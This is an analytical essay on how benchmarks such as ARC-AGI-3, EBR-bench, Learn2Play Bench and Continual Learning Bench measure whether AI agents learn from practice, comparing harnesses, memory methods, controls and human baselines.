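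Which column to use depends on the comparison. A shared interface is the natural choice for comparing models with each other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% when the like-for-like figure was 62.7%. But a shared interface may be unfair if it discards information that one company trained its models to rely on. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", which he accepts if the settings and costs are clearly reported. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers why she pressed a key a minute ago. With it, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

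Comparing scores from different sets of games causes similar confusion. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. Han and colleagues calculate from official results that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games with the standard harness, slightly ahead of Sol.

### Learning or skill at first sight

When Astra was released, OpenAI published a statement by Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, who called the model a step change in how efficiently it learns to solve new environments. The scores show that it solves them efficiently, but it is harder to tell whether it does so by learning, because the action count combines several abilities.

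One of these is planning. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which an agent writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against everything it has seen, and searches inside it for a good sequence of moves. They then removed the search tool. On the fifth level of ls20, the program written by the agent without search correctly predicted all 252 transitions recorded up to that point, so the agent had a good account of the rules so far. It still took 233 actions, while the agent with search took 65. If the agent with search had set the baseline, the other would have scored 0.08 despite having much the same knowledge.

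An agent can also do well on a level without understanding the game. ARC Prize's analysts found that Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The agent could finish that level despite the mistake, so its score looked like successful learning. The second level required the real mechanic, which was matching shapes and pushing them, but the agent kept its mistaken theory and never recovered.

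Even a strong result on the last level doesn't establish that the earlier levels taught the agent anything. It may be good enough at unfamiliar puzzles to solve that level on sight. An experimenter can find out by starting a copy of the agent at a late level without the earlier ones. ARC Prize's testing software can already begin from a selected level. The cleanest version splits a run in two after level *k* − 1, as the Meituan researchers did midway through engineering tasks, and erases one copy's memory and notes before level *k*. Then

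carry-over at level k = actions of the wiped copy − actions of the continuing copy

For example, suppose the baseline on level 5 is 40 actions and two agents each finish it in 30 after playing the first four levels. With their memory of those levels wiped, copies of the first agent need 33 actions and copies of the second need 120. Playing the earlier levels therefore saved the first agent 3 actions and the second 90, though their official scores on the level are identical. The experimenter should compare raw action counts, because the first agent's score is capped at 1.15 with or without its memory.

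This control separates knowledge from partly finished work better than the restart and wiping experiments on long engineering tasks do. Each new level begins from a fixed position, so the continuing agent carries over no half-built solution, and any lead should come from what it knows. Splitting the same run also avoids comparing agents that were good enough to reach level 5 with copies of agents that were not.

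The usual limit of five times the baseline should be much higher for both copies, because the full size of the difference can't be measured if the wiped copy runs out of actions. If some copies still fail, the experimenter should report how many did, along with the action counts for the rest. A third copy that receives only the agent's written notes would show how much of the carry-over is in them. A small difference may mean that a newcomer can learn the rules from level 5 alone. Tests with human players could check this, since people who start at level 5 should need noticeably more actions than people who have played the earlier levels if those levels teach something level 5 doesn't.

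### Does seeing limit the score?

A human tester sees a coloured picture, while the standard harness sends the model the same frame as 4,096 numbers. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026), Banwait argued that this difference holds agents back, and that the score depends on perception rather than planning. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. With the raw numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it took 12 to 24 actions, and with a picture and a description of its structure, it took 12. When the model could also run code, it took 6, compared with about 10 for a person.

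This was a single trial on one tutorial level, as Banwait acknowledges. His second test, on a harder level, is weaker evidence for his claim than it appears. The agent failed with screenshots alone and succeeded in 6 actions when given a briefing, but the briefing explained each object's role and how the game worked, so the agent no longer had to discover the rules.

Banwait then built an agent that runs on a single graphics processor with an openly available model. Its software turns each frame into a perceptual briefing, which lists the objects and their spatial relations and adds guesses about what the objects do. The agent scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, compared with 1.21 for The Duck, which won the first milestone prize. ARC Prize (2026) describes The Duck as a small model that plays by writing and running Python. The two entries used different models, so we can't attribute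 all of the improvement to perception. On the public games, the agent scored 63.5% in a run with the briefing and 59.4% in a run without it. This four-point difference between single runs is modest support for the idea that perception governs the score.

In a larger test, Han and colleagues replaced the number grids with images in the official setup for all 25 public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 47.3. They then relaxed the limits and added memory in stages. One continuous conversation with compaction brought the score to 65.8, and written notes brought it to 70.1. A store of every past frame, which the model could reopen and enlarge, raised it to 94.1, and access to exact pixel values raised it to 99.0. When they put the number grids back into this complete harness, the score stayed about the same and the agent needed slightly more actions.

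So a model can play these games well from numbers if its harness lets it keep and re-examine what it has seen. OpenAI's result for Sol supports this, since the score almost tripled while the frames remained text. Perception seems to limit agents with poor memory much more than agents with good memory, so "perception, not planning" is too simple. Better vision also helps only up to a point. On 23 games that Banwait had not used to develop his own software, it reconstructed every grid correctly, but its guesses from a single frame about what the objects did were right only 6% to 50% of the time, so the agent had to act to find out the rest.

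## Letting an agent practise the same problem repeatedly

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 finishes each level once and moves on, so the benchmark doesn't test most of what people mean by practice. To study practice, an experimenter can give an agent the same problem perhaps ten times, let it take notes, and tell it that only the last few attempts count. Because the earlier attempts aren't scored, the agent can use them to try ideas that may fail. A control group of identical agents starts the scored attempts with little practice.

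Two benchmarks from 2026 build on this idea. EBR-bench gives agents the rules of the board game Earthborne Rangers and measures whether they learn to play it well through practice. Learn2Play Bench withholds the rules of its 20 text games, so agents must discover them by playing.

### Thirty playthroughs without progress

Each EBR-bench playthrough covers the first five days of a 20- to 25-day campaign. The 21 objectives are missions, rewards and notable events. According to Epoch AI, the agent receives a shortened rulebook and an explanation of the scoring, but must discover the objectives itself. It can look up any card, read the full rules and edit a folder of notes. The harness compacts the context several times per playthrough, so the agent can reliably keep specific facts only in its notes.

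At the launch in July 2026, agents played 10 or 30 times and were scored on their average over the last fifth of those playthroughs. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had reached. Newer models outscored models from a year earlier, but Epoch AI attributed this to higher starting scores. With only one to three runs per model, an improvement of an objective or so could have gone unnoticed, but not one that brought an agent close to the expert.

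Much of the agents' trouble came from fatigue. A player's deck of cards is also her health and her remaining time, because each point of fatigue removes a card and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds in a day, while random play takes 3.5 and gets about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which left them fewer than 8 rounds. Even after practice, they tended to pursue objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that attack the player. Other experiments could also measure something like fatigue per round, since it can detect gains in skill too small to complete another objective.

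### Too little exploration

Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. Epoch AI thinks the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles give 32 broad types of deck. In the long version of the test, an agent had 24 practice playthroughs to try them, but each model used its most-used type for between 50% and 100% of its practice. Newer models did not explore more widely. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

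An agent that explores this little can have a flat curve even if its memory is perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its usual deck can score at most 10 and the agent already scores 9 with it. Excellent notes on playing that deck can add only one point. A better deck might allow 18, but the agent will play it badly at first and score perhaps 5. If it compares 5 with 9 and goes back to the old deck, it will never find out how well it could do with the new one. Going back would be sensible if every playthrough counted, but here low practice scores weren't penalised.

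An experimenter can separate poor exploration from poor memory by assigning the decks. If agents score higher after having to use a new deck type in every practice playthrough, they had been exploring too little. If their scores stay flat, either they aren't retaining what they learn or something else is limiting them.

The strategy guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives but still left agents well below the expert, so they apparently had trouble carrying out good advice as well as finding it. The more effective guide that replaced it in late July also recommends a particular deck, which may explain part of the difference, though explicit steps are easier to follow than general advice.

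Epoch AI noted that, despite its negative result, someone might still find a simple way to get more out of the models. It had also tried giving agents code execution and running them in the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex, without significant improvement, but only in informal experiments.

### What changed between July and October

Epoch AI revised the benchmark on 27 July. It began scoring the better of the last two playthroughs, ran each model at least ten times, and added the control group that plays only twice. The first learning scores, which measure the practised agents' lead over this control group, were either indistinguishable from zero or negative. Epoch AI attributes this to poor note-taking. An agent could well get a negative score if it writes down a wrong conclusion early and then follows it for eight playthroughs.

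Epoch AI then found that scores depended on when the harness compacts the context. It ran five models at a threshold of 250,000 tokens and at about 90% of the context window, with these results:

| Model | Score at the lower threshold minus score at the higher one (percentage points) | The same in objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
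| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Fable 5 played better when it could see more of its past, but GPT-5.5 scored almost three objectives lower. For a few weeks, Epoch AI published each model's better result, which slightly inflates scores. If scores vary by 3 objectives between runs, the better of two ten-run averages will be about half an objective too high even when the threshold makes no difference. Since September, Epoch AI has used a threshold of 250,000 tokens for every model except the Fable series.

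GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the Epoch AI staff page of Benjamin Ou, a researcher on the project. The card let it avoid most of the fatigue management and travel planning that the benchmark was meant to test. Earlier models had played the card but had not exploited it this way. Epoch AI banned the card, then checked several other leading models and found that the ban hardly affected their scores.

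The ban rules out arguably the best thing an agent could learn from practice, which is that one card beats the whole game. An employee who found such a shortcut would deserve credit for it. Epoch AI says it wants to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model finds "one weird trick". That seems a reasonable choice, but it makes agents harder to compare with people. The best human player also used the card, so the human record of 21 comes from an easier game than the one agents now play.

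Astra's perfect scores alone also don't show that it learned the trick through practice, because it could have spotted the card's power when it first read the card list. An experimenter could settle this by noting in which playthrough each agent first uses the card that way and checking whether the control group also finds the trick.

By October the learning scores had changed. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. Epoch AI reports that more capable models also take better notes, which is consistent with these gains, but nobody has tested whether the notes caused them. Epoch AI now runs each model five times. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 objectives, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups of five runs is about ±4.4 objectives. A gain of 5 would then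 fall just outside what chance would usually produce, while a gain of 2 or 3 in one model could be chance. Similar gains in several models would be stronger evidence.

Epoch AI also tried 18 playthroughs but dropped the idea because the extra ones added little beyond the first ten. People can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game, so the agents may be learning the easy lessons early and then stalling. To help them explore more, Epoch AI now runs a separate version in which a head agent can have up to four subagents play games at the same time. The scored playthroughs can't start until all the practice is over.

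### The outside audit

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs to review the original version of the benchmark in July. The auditors admired the game and found one software bug, which Epoch AI fixed in late August. They were more critical of the test of learning, writing that it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that its conditions kept agents from showing how well they could learn.

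The auditors' most concrete evidence came from the agents' notes, which the agents filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and in which they left contradictions unresolved. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and timing compactions to fall between stages of the game. Epoch AI declined all three because it considers keeping good notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure.

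The auditors also wanted every model to use the same compaction method. Epoch AI called this suggestion compelling but kept each provider's own method, since that is what customers would use. Differences between companies' models on EBR-bench may therefore be partly due to their compaction services. Epoch AI followed the auditors' other advice at least in part. It ran a two-playthrough control instead of switching notes or compaction off, and it tried longer runs before abandoning them.

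The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. Epoch AI concedes that its benchmark probably doesn't capture the most that models can learn, and says it prefers to see how they do "out of the box". That result is useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent as it comes. The auditors' version is better for judging whether an agent could pick up a dangerous skill, because users can write better scaffolding, and a flat curve under minimal support is weak evidence of what an agent could do with more.

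### Twenty games with hidden rules

EBR-bench is slow and expensive, and its outcomes depend on the draw of the cards. Learn2Play Bench, which appeared in October 2026, is small and exact by comparison. In each game, the agent reads a description of the situation and a list of legal actions, picks an action, and sees what happens. In Poisoner, for example, the agent chooses dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts and refuses.

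Li and colleagues count every episode, unlike Epoch AI. The five hardest games have triple weight, so they make up half of the total. Eleven models played in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents that gives them a command line and files. Eight are shown here, with scores as a percentage of each game's reference maximum. Learning gain is the late score minus the early score, and slope is the average rise in score per episode.

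| Model in OpenCode | Average best score | Average score | Learning gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | +4.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | +3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 | +3.72 |
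| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.83 |

All eleven models improved, in sharp contrast to the results on EBR-bench at its launch. Differences between the games probably explain much of this. A Learn2Play game is short and deterministic, so one test can settle a question about a rule, while judging a strategy in Earthborne Rangers may take several long playthroughs.

Opus 5.5 had the highest scores, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. If scores in the middle episodes are about halfway between the early and late ones, an agent's early score is its average minus half its learning gain. By this rough estimate, Opus 5.5 rose from about 50 to 73 and Qwen from about 39 to 64, so Qwen started 11 points lower and still finished behind. Opus 5.5 may have guessed more of the rules at the outset or found them within the first episode or two, and neither would show up in the learning gain.

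The order reverses when each model's gain is measured as a share of the improvement still available to it. Opus 5.5 closed about 46% of the distance between its early score and the maximum, and Qwen closed about 41%. Qwen's lead in raw learning gain is also uncertain, because it is 2.2 points and a model's gain typically varies by about 4 points from one set of runs to the next.

GPT-5 Mini's results show that a learning gain doesn't guarantee a better score. The model improved by 9.2 points in OpenCode. In a simpler harness that erased everything between episodes, it did not improve, as expected, but it averaged 30.5, against 22.3 in OpenCode. By the same rough calculation, its OpenCode score reached only about 27 by the end, still below the simpler harness's average. Li and colleagues did not run OpenCode with its memory wiped, so we can't tell from the table how much of any model's score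 in that harness came from experience.

### Why full histories often beat distilled lessons

To find out what is worth keeping between episodes, Li and colleagues gave Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini six kinds of memory. These are the averages over the three models:

| Method | What carries over to the next episode | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | nothing | 33.0 | −1.6 |
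| Memory | complete records of earlier episodes | 44.5 | +11.4 |
| EvoTest | a guiding prompt that the system rewrites, and a program that tracks the game state | 43.7 | +6.2 |
| Reflexion | short written lessons from each episode | 41.2 | +10.0 |
| ReasoningBank | a collection of reasoning lessons from successes and failures | 39.3 | +6.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | procedures taken from successful episodes only | 34.6 | +0.8 |

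Pasting in the full record, without any reflection or processing, did best on both measures. Li and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that keeps only the lessons it drew can't go back and check them. In GemForge, a game about combining gems into more valuable ones, one run of EvoTest with Opus 5 tried fusing jade with opal and got slag. The system later wrote a prompt forbidding all fusions of higher-tier gems, including combinations it had never tried, and the score barely moved over the last four episodes. With the original record, the agent could have seen that the ban rested on a single failure.

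However, keeping the evidence doesn't ensure that an agent will use it well. In a GemForge run in OpenCode, where earlier play stays available in the session, Opus 5 also concluded from a failed fusion that it should never combine gems of the third tier. It then treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated a plan worth 426 points, when the maximum was 791. Li and colleagues say that the EvoTest case doesn't prove that compression caused the difference in averages. The poor result for Agent Workflow Memory suggests that lessons may also fall short when a method ignores failed episodes, because this discards a lot of information about hidden rules, especially early on, when most attempts fail.

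Keeping the full record also doesn't always score best. Reflexion had a higher average best score across the three models, 60.0 against 57.6 for the full record, and with Opus 5 alone EvoTest averaged 51.3 against 48.2. Many of these gaps are within the variation between runs. It is much clearer that remembering something useful beats remembering nothing than which way of remembering works best.

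Full records are expensive too. With Kimi K3, the Memory method used 1.26 million input tokens per episode, against 0.38 million for Reflexion. With Opus 5, it cost about $3.09 per episode, against $0.79. The Memory method also works only while the whole history fits in the context window. Five to ten short games usually fit, but ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers do not. GPT-5.5 played that game better when the harness summarised more often. Li and colleagues suggest linking each written rule to the interactions behind it, so that an agent can keep a short lesson and look up the evidence when something contradicts the lesson.

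### The harness matters as much as the model

OpenCode did better than all of these memory methods with both Kimi K3 and Opus 5. It lets the model decide when to reread earlier feedback, run a calculation, or send several moves at once. The model developers' own commercial harnesses did better still. Opus 5 had an average best score of 81.8 and a learning gain of 27.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 74.5 and 21.3 in OpenCode, and it cost about a quarter as much per episode. Switching GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to OpenAI's Codex raised its average best score from 57.0 to 74.3 and its learning gain from 14.5 to 22.2.

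Sol appears to learn much less than Opus 5 when both run in OpenCode, but in Codex it almost exactly matches Opus 5's OpenCode results. Li and colleagues suggest this is because companies train models on their own harnesses and design the harnesses around them. They didn't test this explanation, but comparing every model in one neutral harness may rank them partly by how well that harness suits them.

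### The same rules in a changed scene

An agent that replays an identical game can improve by working out the rule or by remembering that the third dish on the menu was safe. Only the rule helps when the menu changes. In ten of the 20 games, the characters, objects or layout therefore change with every episode while the rules stay the same. As a control, Li and colleagues had agents play ten episodes of each of these games with nothing changed between episodes, and compared the slopes.

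| Agent | Slope, changing scenes | Slope, same scene | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.23 | 4.90 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.34 | 4.49 | 2.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.78 | 3.72 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.76 | 4.50 | 1.73 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.31 | 4.19 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.51 | 4.10 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.57 | 3.16 | −0.41 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 3.77 | 4.30 | 0.52 |
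| Sol in Codex | 2.71 | 2.51 | −0.19 |

Sonnet 5 has the steepest slope of all when the scene repeats, at 4.90 points per episode, which would add about 44 points from the first episode to the tenth. With changing scenes it would gain about 20, so more than half of its apparent learning seems specific to the repeated scene. Opus 5 kept most of its slope when the scenes changed.

The game SynergyCorp, in which a player has to please a series of bosses, illustrates the difference. In the tenth episode of one run, three agents met the same new bosses and had 30 actions each. Opus 5 had learned in earlier episodes which objects on a boss's desk predict what that boss likes, so it picked good actions at once and scored 137. Sonnet 5 tested each boss from scratch and scored 67, while Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to probe each boss and scored 84. By contrast, GPT-5 Mini wrote itself a policy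 in Poisoner of always serving the dish at the same place on the menu, although the king had both accepted and refused dishes from that place.

A small drop doesn't show that an agent has learned a lesson that transfers, because an agent that learns nothing also has a small drop. The version of Opus 5 that forgets everything between episodes has a drop of about zero. The slope with changing scenes is the best evidence of transfer, so readers should look at it first. A fast learner can also have a small drop. If Codex solves a repeated scene by its second episode, its slope will be low because its score can't rise any further, and changing the scene won't lower the slope much. Publishing the average scores for both conditions would reveal this.

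In the main results for the changing games, these models' slopes varied by 1 to 2 points between single trials, and averaging three trials reduces that variation by less than half. So differences of less than a point could easily be noise, though the drop for Sonnet 5 is probably real. The Qwen figures also cover nine games instead of ten.

Learning a correct rule that transfers may not raise an agent's score, because the agent also has to plan with it. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms and has to discover taboos about who can sleep where. One Opus 5 run stated the relevant taboos correctly, but it filled the rooms one guest at a time and had no safe room left for the last guest. In the next episode, it reserved rooms in advance. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests had also changed, so the change of plan is better evidence of learning than the score.

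### How people did

Both teams tested people on the same games. Epoch AI recruited its 15 players from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. It paid them for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 objectives and another 25% for reaching 15. They played on a website with the same game engine and information as the agents. They had ten playthroughs, with the last two scored, but could stop early if they announced beforehand that their next two would count. Since the release of Astra, the leading models have beaten the median human player on average and occasionally matched the best.

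Li and colleagues paid college students to take part and gave extra rewards for the highest scores. The students could not use AI tools or write code. The paper's main finding is that the best students achieved higher peak scores than any agent. The top student's best score in each game averaged 84.3, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code and 80.1 for Opus 5.5 in OpenCode.

That comparison favours people. Li and colleagues got the 84.3 by picking the highest scorer among 21 to 30 players separately for each game, so it isn't any single student's score. The agents' figures are averages of three runs, and the best of 25 runs would score higher. The average student had a best score of 43.6, below that of every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. Even the agents with no memory between episodes had best scores of 49 to 55.

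The top students averaged 53.5 over all episodes, well below the 61.0 of Opus 5.5, so they made some poor attempts on the way to their high peaks. Li and colleagues compared the three best students in each fixed game with six versions of Opus 5. Action sequences in consecutive episodes had a similarity of 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents, where 1 would mean identical. After a drop in score, students set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and agents did so 22% of the time. People seem more willing to abandon a strategy that works fairly well, which the agents in Earthborne Rangers failed to do with their decks.

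This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The 33% is 13 of 39 cases, and a gap of this size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Li and colleagues chose the students for their high scores, which makes new personal bests more likely, but included every agent run, even those of the version with no memory. The winners also don't always explore more. In Model Auditor, where players must work out how an unfamiliar machine behaves, the two best students had almost stopped testing it by the fourth episode. Agents did better there by writing programs to check their theories, which the students were not allowed to do.

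Both studies compute learning somewhat differently for people and for agents. Epoch AI compares agents with an unpractised group, but compares people with their own first two playthroughs because it can't wipe their memory. A separate group of people could play just twice with instructions to score as high as possible, but people differ far more from one another than copies of a model do. With 13 players, some of whom already knew the game, the differences between the groups would probably hide the effect of practice.

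The two methods can give different scores for the same amount of learning. Exploring in the first two playthroughs can inflate a person's learning score, whereas agents in the control group try their best from the start, which raises the baseline and lowers the agents' learning score. A gain of 5 objectives therefore probably reflects less learning for a person than for an agent. Epoch AI could make the scores more comparable by also scoring agents with the method used for people, but an agent that ends its practice games early, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, would then get a misleadingly high learning score.

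Learn2Play Bench uses the same formulas for students and agents, but some students' records have fewer episodes than the agents' complete series. Choosing players by their highest score also favours those who had one outstanding episode. The student chosen for PrimordialSoup, a game about finding chemical recipes, earned the maximum score in the first episode and so could not improve. The average over all the students is safer for comparing how fast people and agents learn. Their average learning gain was 10.4 points, about half of Opus 5's gain in OpenCode.

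## Running an agent through a sequence of related tasks

Lifelong-learning evaluation gives an agent a sequence of different problems in a shared environment and lets it carry its memory from one to the next. Similarly, an employee does different tasks with the same software and colleagues, and improves because some of what she learns on one task applies to the next.

### Scoring each item before the agent learns from it

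The basic rule is that the agent must answer an item and receive its score before it may learn from that item. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, write *S* for everything the agent has accumulated. In simplified form, item *t* then involves two steps in a fixed order:

answerₜ = agent(itemₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

Sₜ = update(Sₜ₋₁, experienceₜ)

The agent gets feedback on each item only after answering it, so any learning reflected in its score on item *t* must come from earlier items. The experimenter therefore needs no separate test. StreamBench applied this rule in 2024 to streams of existing test questions, telling the model after each answer whether it was right. In ContinualSkillBench, the agent receives a task along with its library of skills (written procedures that it keeps in files), does the task, and only then sees the evaluator's feedback. It may then add or edit skills for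 use in later tasks.

*Continual Learning Exam* departs from the rule in one of its two settings, where an agent that fails a level gets feedback and one more submission, and a pass on either submission counts. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, this raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Much of that rise may come from fixing a fault that the feedback pointed out, or from having another try. One combination passed fewer levels with the second chance (10.0%, compared with 11.3% without it), so either results vary by a point or more between runs or the feedback did harm.

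The benchmark's team could still apply the rule to its own data. Every agent attempts the first level of all 120 tasks, so the team could compare first-submission pass rates on those levels in the two settings. Agents that had received feedback on earlier tasks should have a higher pass rate if they learned from it.

The experimenter also has to decide how to order the items, what feedback to give, and when to wipe the memory. Recent benchmarks differ on all of these:

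| Work | Order | Feedback after an item | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | shuffled within each stage, where the task allows | depends on the task, and none in Cohort Studies | kept throughout one task, with a wiped control |
| *ContinualSkillBench* | fixed, from easy to hard | the evaluator's assessment | kept for 100 tasks, with a wiped control |
| Yan and colleagues | three different shuffles | only what the agent can judge for itself | kept within one benchmark or across six, with a control that keeps nothing |
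| *Continual Learning Exam* | one fixed order | pass or fail, plus the type of failure in one setting | kept across 120 tasks, with no wiped control |

The choice of feedback is easy to underrate. An agent that has to judge its own work may record a wrong answer as a success and repeat the method. Agents often have to judge their own work in real deployments, so withholding the correct result is realistic. But it makes a flat score harder to interpret, because the agent may be a poor learner or may never have found out that it was wrong.

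### Six sequences and how they change

Continual Learning Bench consists of six sequences with 301 instances in total.

| Task | Instances | What the agent can carry forward | What changes during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable Poker | 120 hands | each opponent's fixed strategy | the opponent changes four times, and two earlier ones return |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 radio scans | a map of the channels in use | more transmitters become active |
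| Database Exploration | 40 questions | table layout, units and oddities | a migration after question 20 |
| Cohort Studies | 20 datasets | how patients' traits affect survival | each of five studies uses its own variables |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 bugs | where the code is and how to test it | a second repository replaces the first after nine bugs |
| Sales Prediction | 12 forecasts | past sales and growth rates | the visible shop rotates, and irrelevant columns come and go |

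Only the database migration invalidates facts the agent has already learned. In poker, a strategy that beat the last opponent may lose to the next one, but it becomes useful again when the old opponent returns. In the spectrum, cohort and sales tasks, the underlying structure stays the same and the agent sees a different part of it. Asawa and colleagues describe the change in the spectrum task as "epistemic rather than real". An agent that ignored all new information would do badly in the database task, but an agent in the spectrum task should never discard a channel it has seen. So not all of these tasks test how agents cope with concept drift.

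The spectrum task is the simplest of the six. The agent receives a list of the signals a sensor has detected in a radio band and reports which parts of the band transmitters occupy. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, so the agent has to remember those it can't currently detect. The score is the overlap between the reported and true occupied spectrum, divided by the total range that either covers. With their memory wiped, all 12 systems scored almost exactly 19.8 out of 90. They probably all reported only the signals in the current scan, so differences in general ability had no effect. With its full history, GPT-5.4 scored 46.2, and the whole improvement came from the information it had kept.

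### Full history against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience forward. The plainest keeps the whole conversation in the context window. The notepad gives the model a page of notes that it rewrites as it works and reads at every step. ACE maintains a "playbook" of memories and updates it after each instance. Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves relevant ones, as described earlier, while Claude Code and Codex keep one continuous conversation and compact it when it grows too long. Each system ran every task five times, except Codex, which usually ran once. These are the averages over the six tasks, with 95% intervals:

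| System | Model | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
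| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

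All 12 systems gained something on average, so carrying experience forward helps. The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues mainly conclude that keeping the full history works better than using systems built to manage memory.

The comparison is less one-sided when we hold the model constant. With Sonnet 4.6, full history gained clearly more than the notepad. With GPT-5.4, full history gained far more on average than ACE or the notepad and tied with Mem0, although full history's interval is very wide. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad came out slightly ahead. Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard on Snorkel AI's website has somewhat different figures for the same systems, and it shows Mem0 gaining more than full history with GPT-5.4 (22.4% against 18.9%). Nobody ran Mem0 or ACE with Sonnet, the model that did best with full history. The evidence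 therefore supports a narrower claim, that elaborate memory systems have not outperformed full history by enough to justify their complexity, at least while the history still fits in the context window.

### Which sequences produced a learning curve

An average over six tasks hides where the learning took place. The following normalised gains, in per cent, come from applying the benchmark's formula to its published totals for each task:

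| Task | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Full history, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales Prediction | 71 | 65 | 75 | 57 | 42 |
| Database Exploration | 25 | 44 | 11 | 24 | 36 |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 24 | 35 | 23 | 38 | 20 |
| Codebase Adaptation | 23 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 27 |
| Cohort Studies | 7 | −13 | 16 | −2 | −3 |
| Exploitable Poker | 3 | 7 | −25 | −4 | −2 |

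Sales Prediction accounts for nearly half of the best system's 25.4% average, which would be about 16% without it. The system's published learning curves are consistent with this. In the sales task, its score rose by the third forecast and stayed high, while its wiped copy's score fluctuated. In the spectrum task, its score rose steadily as the agent filled in its map. In the database task, the gain came mainly from avoiding the zeros that the wiped copy often scored.

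Asawa and colleagues describe the gain on the other three tasks as minimal, with overlapping curves. This seems too harsh for bug fixing, where the best system gained 23%, about the same as it did on the spectrum task. However, the bug-fixing task has only 19 instances and a single wiped run as its baseline, so much of the gain could come from a few bugs that happened to go badly for the wiped copy.

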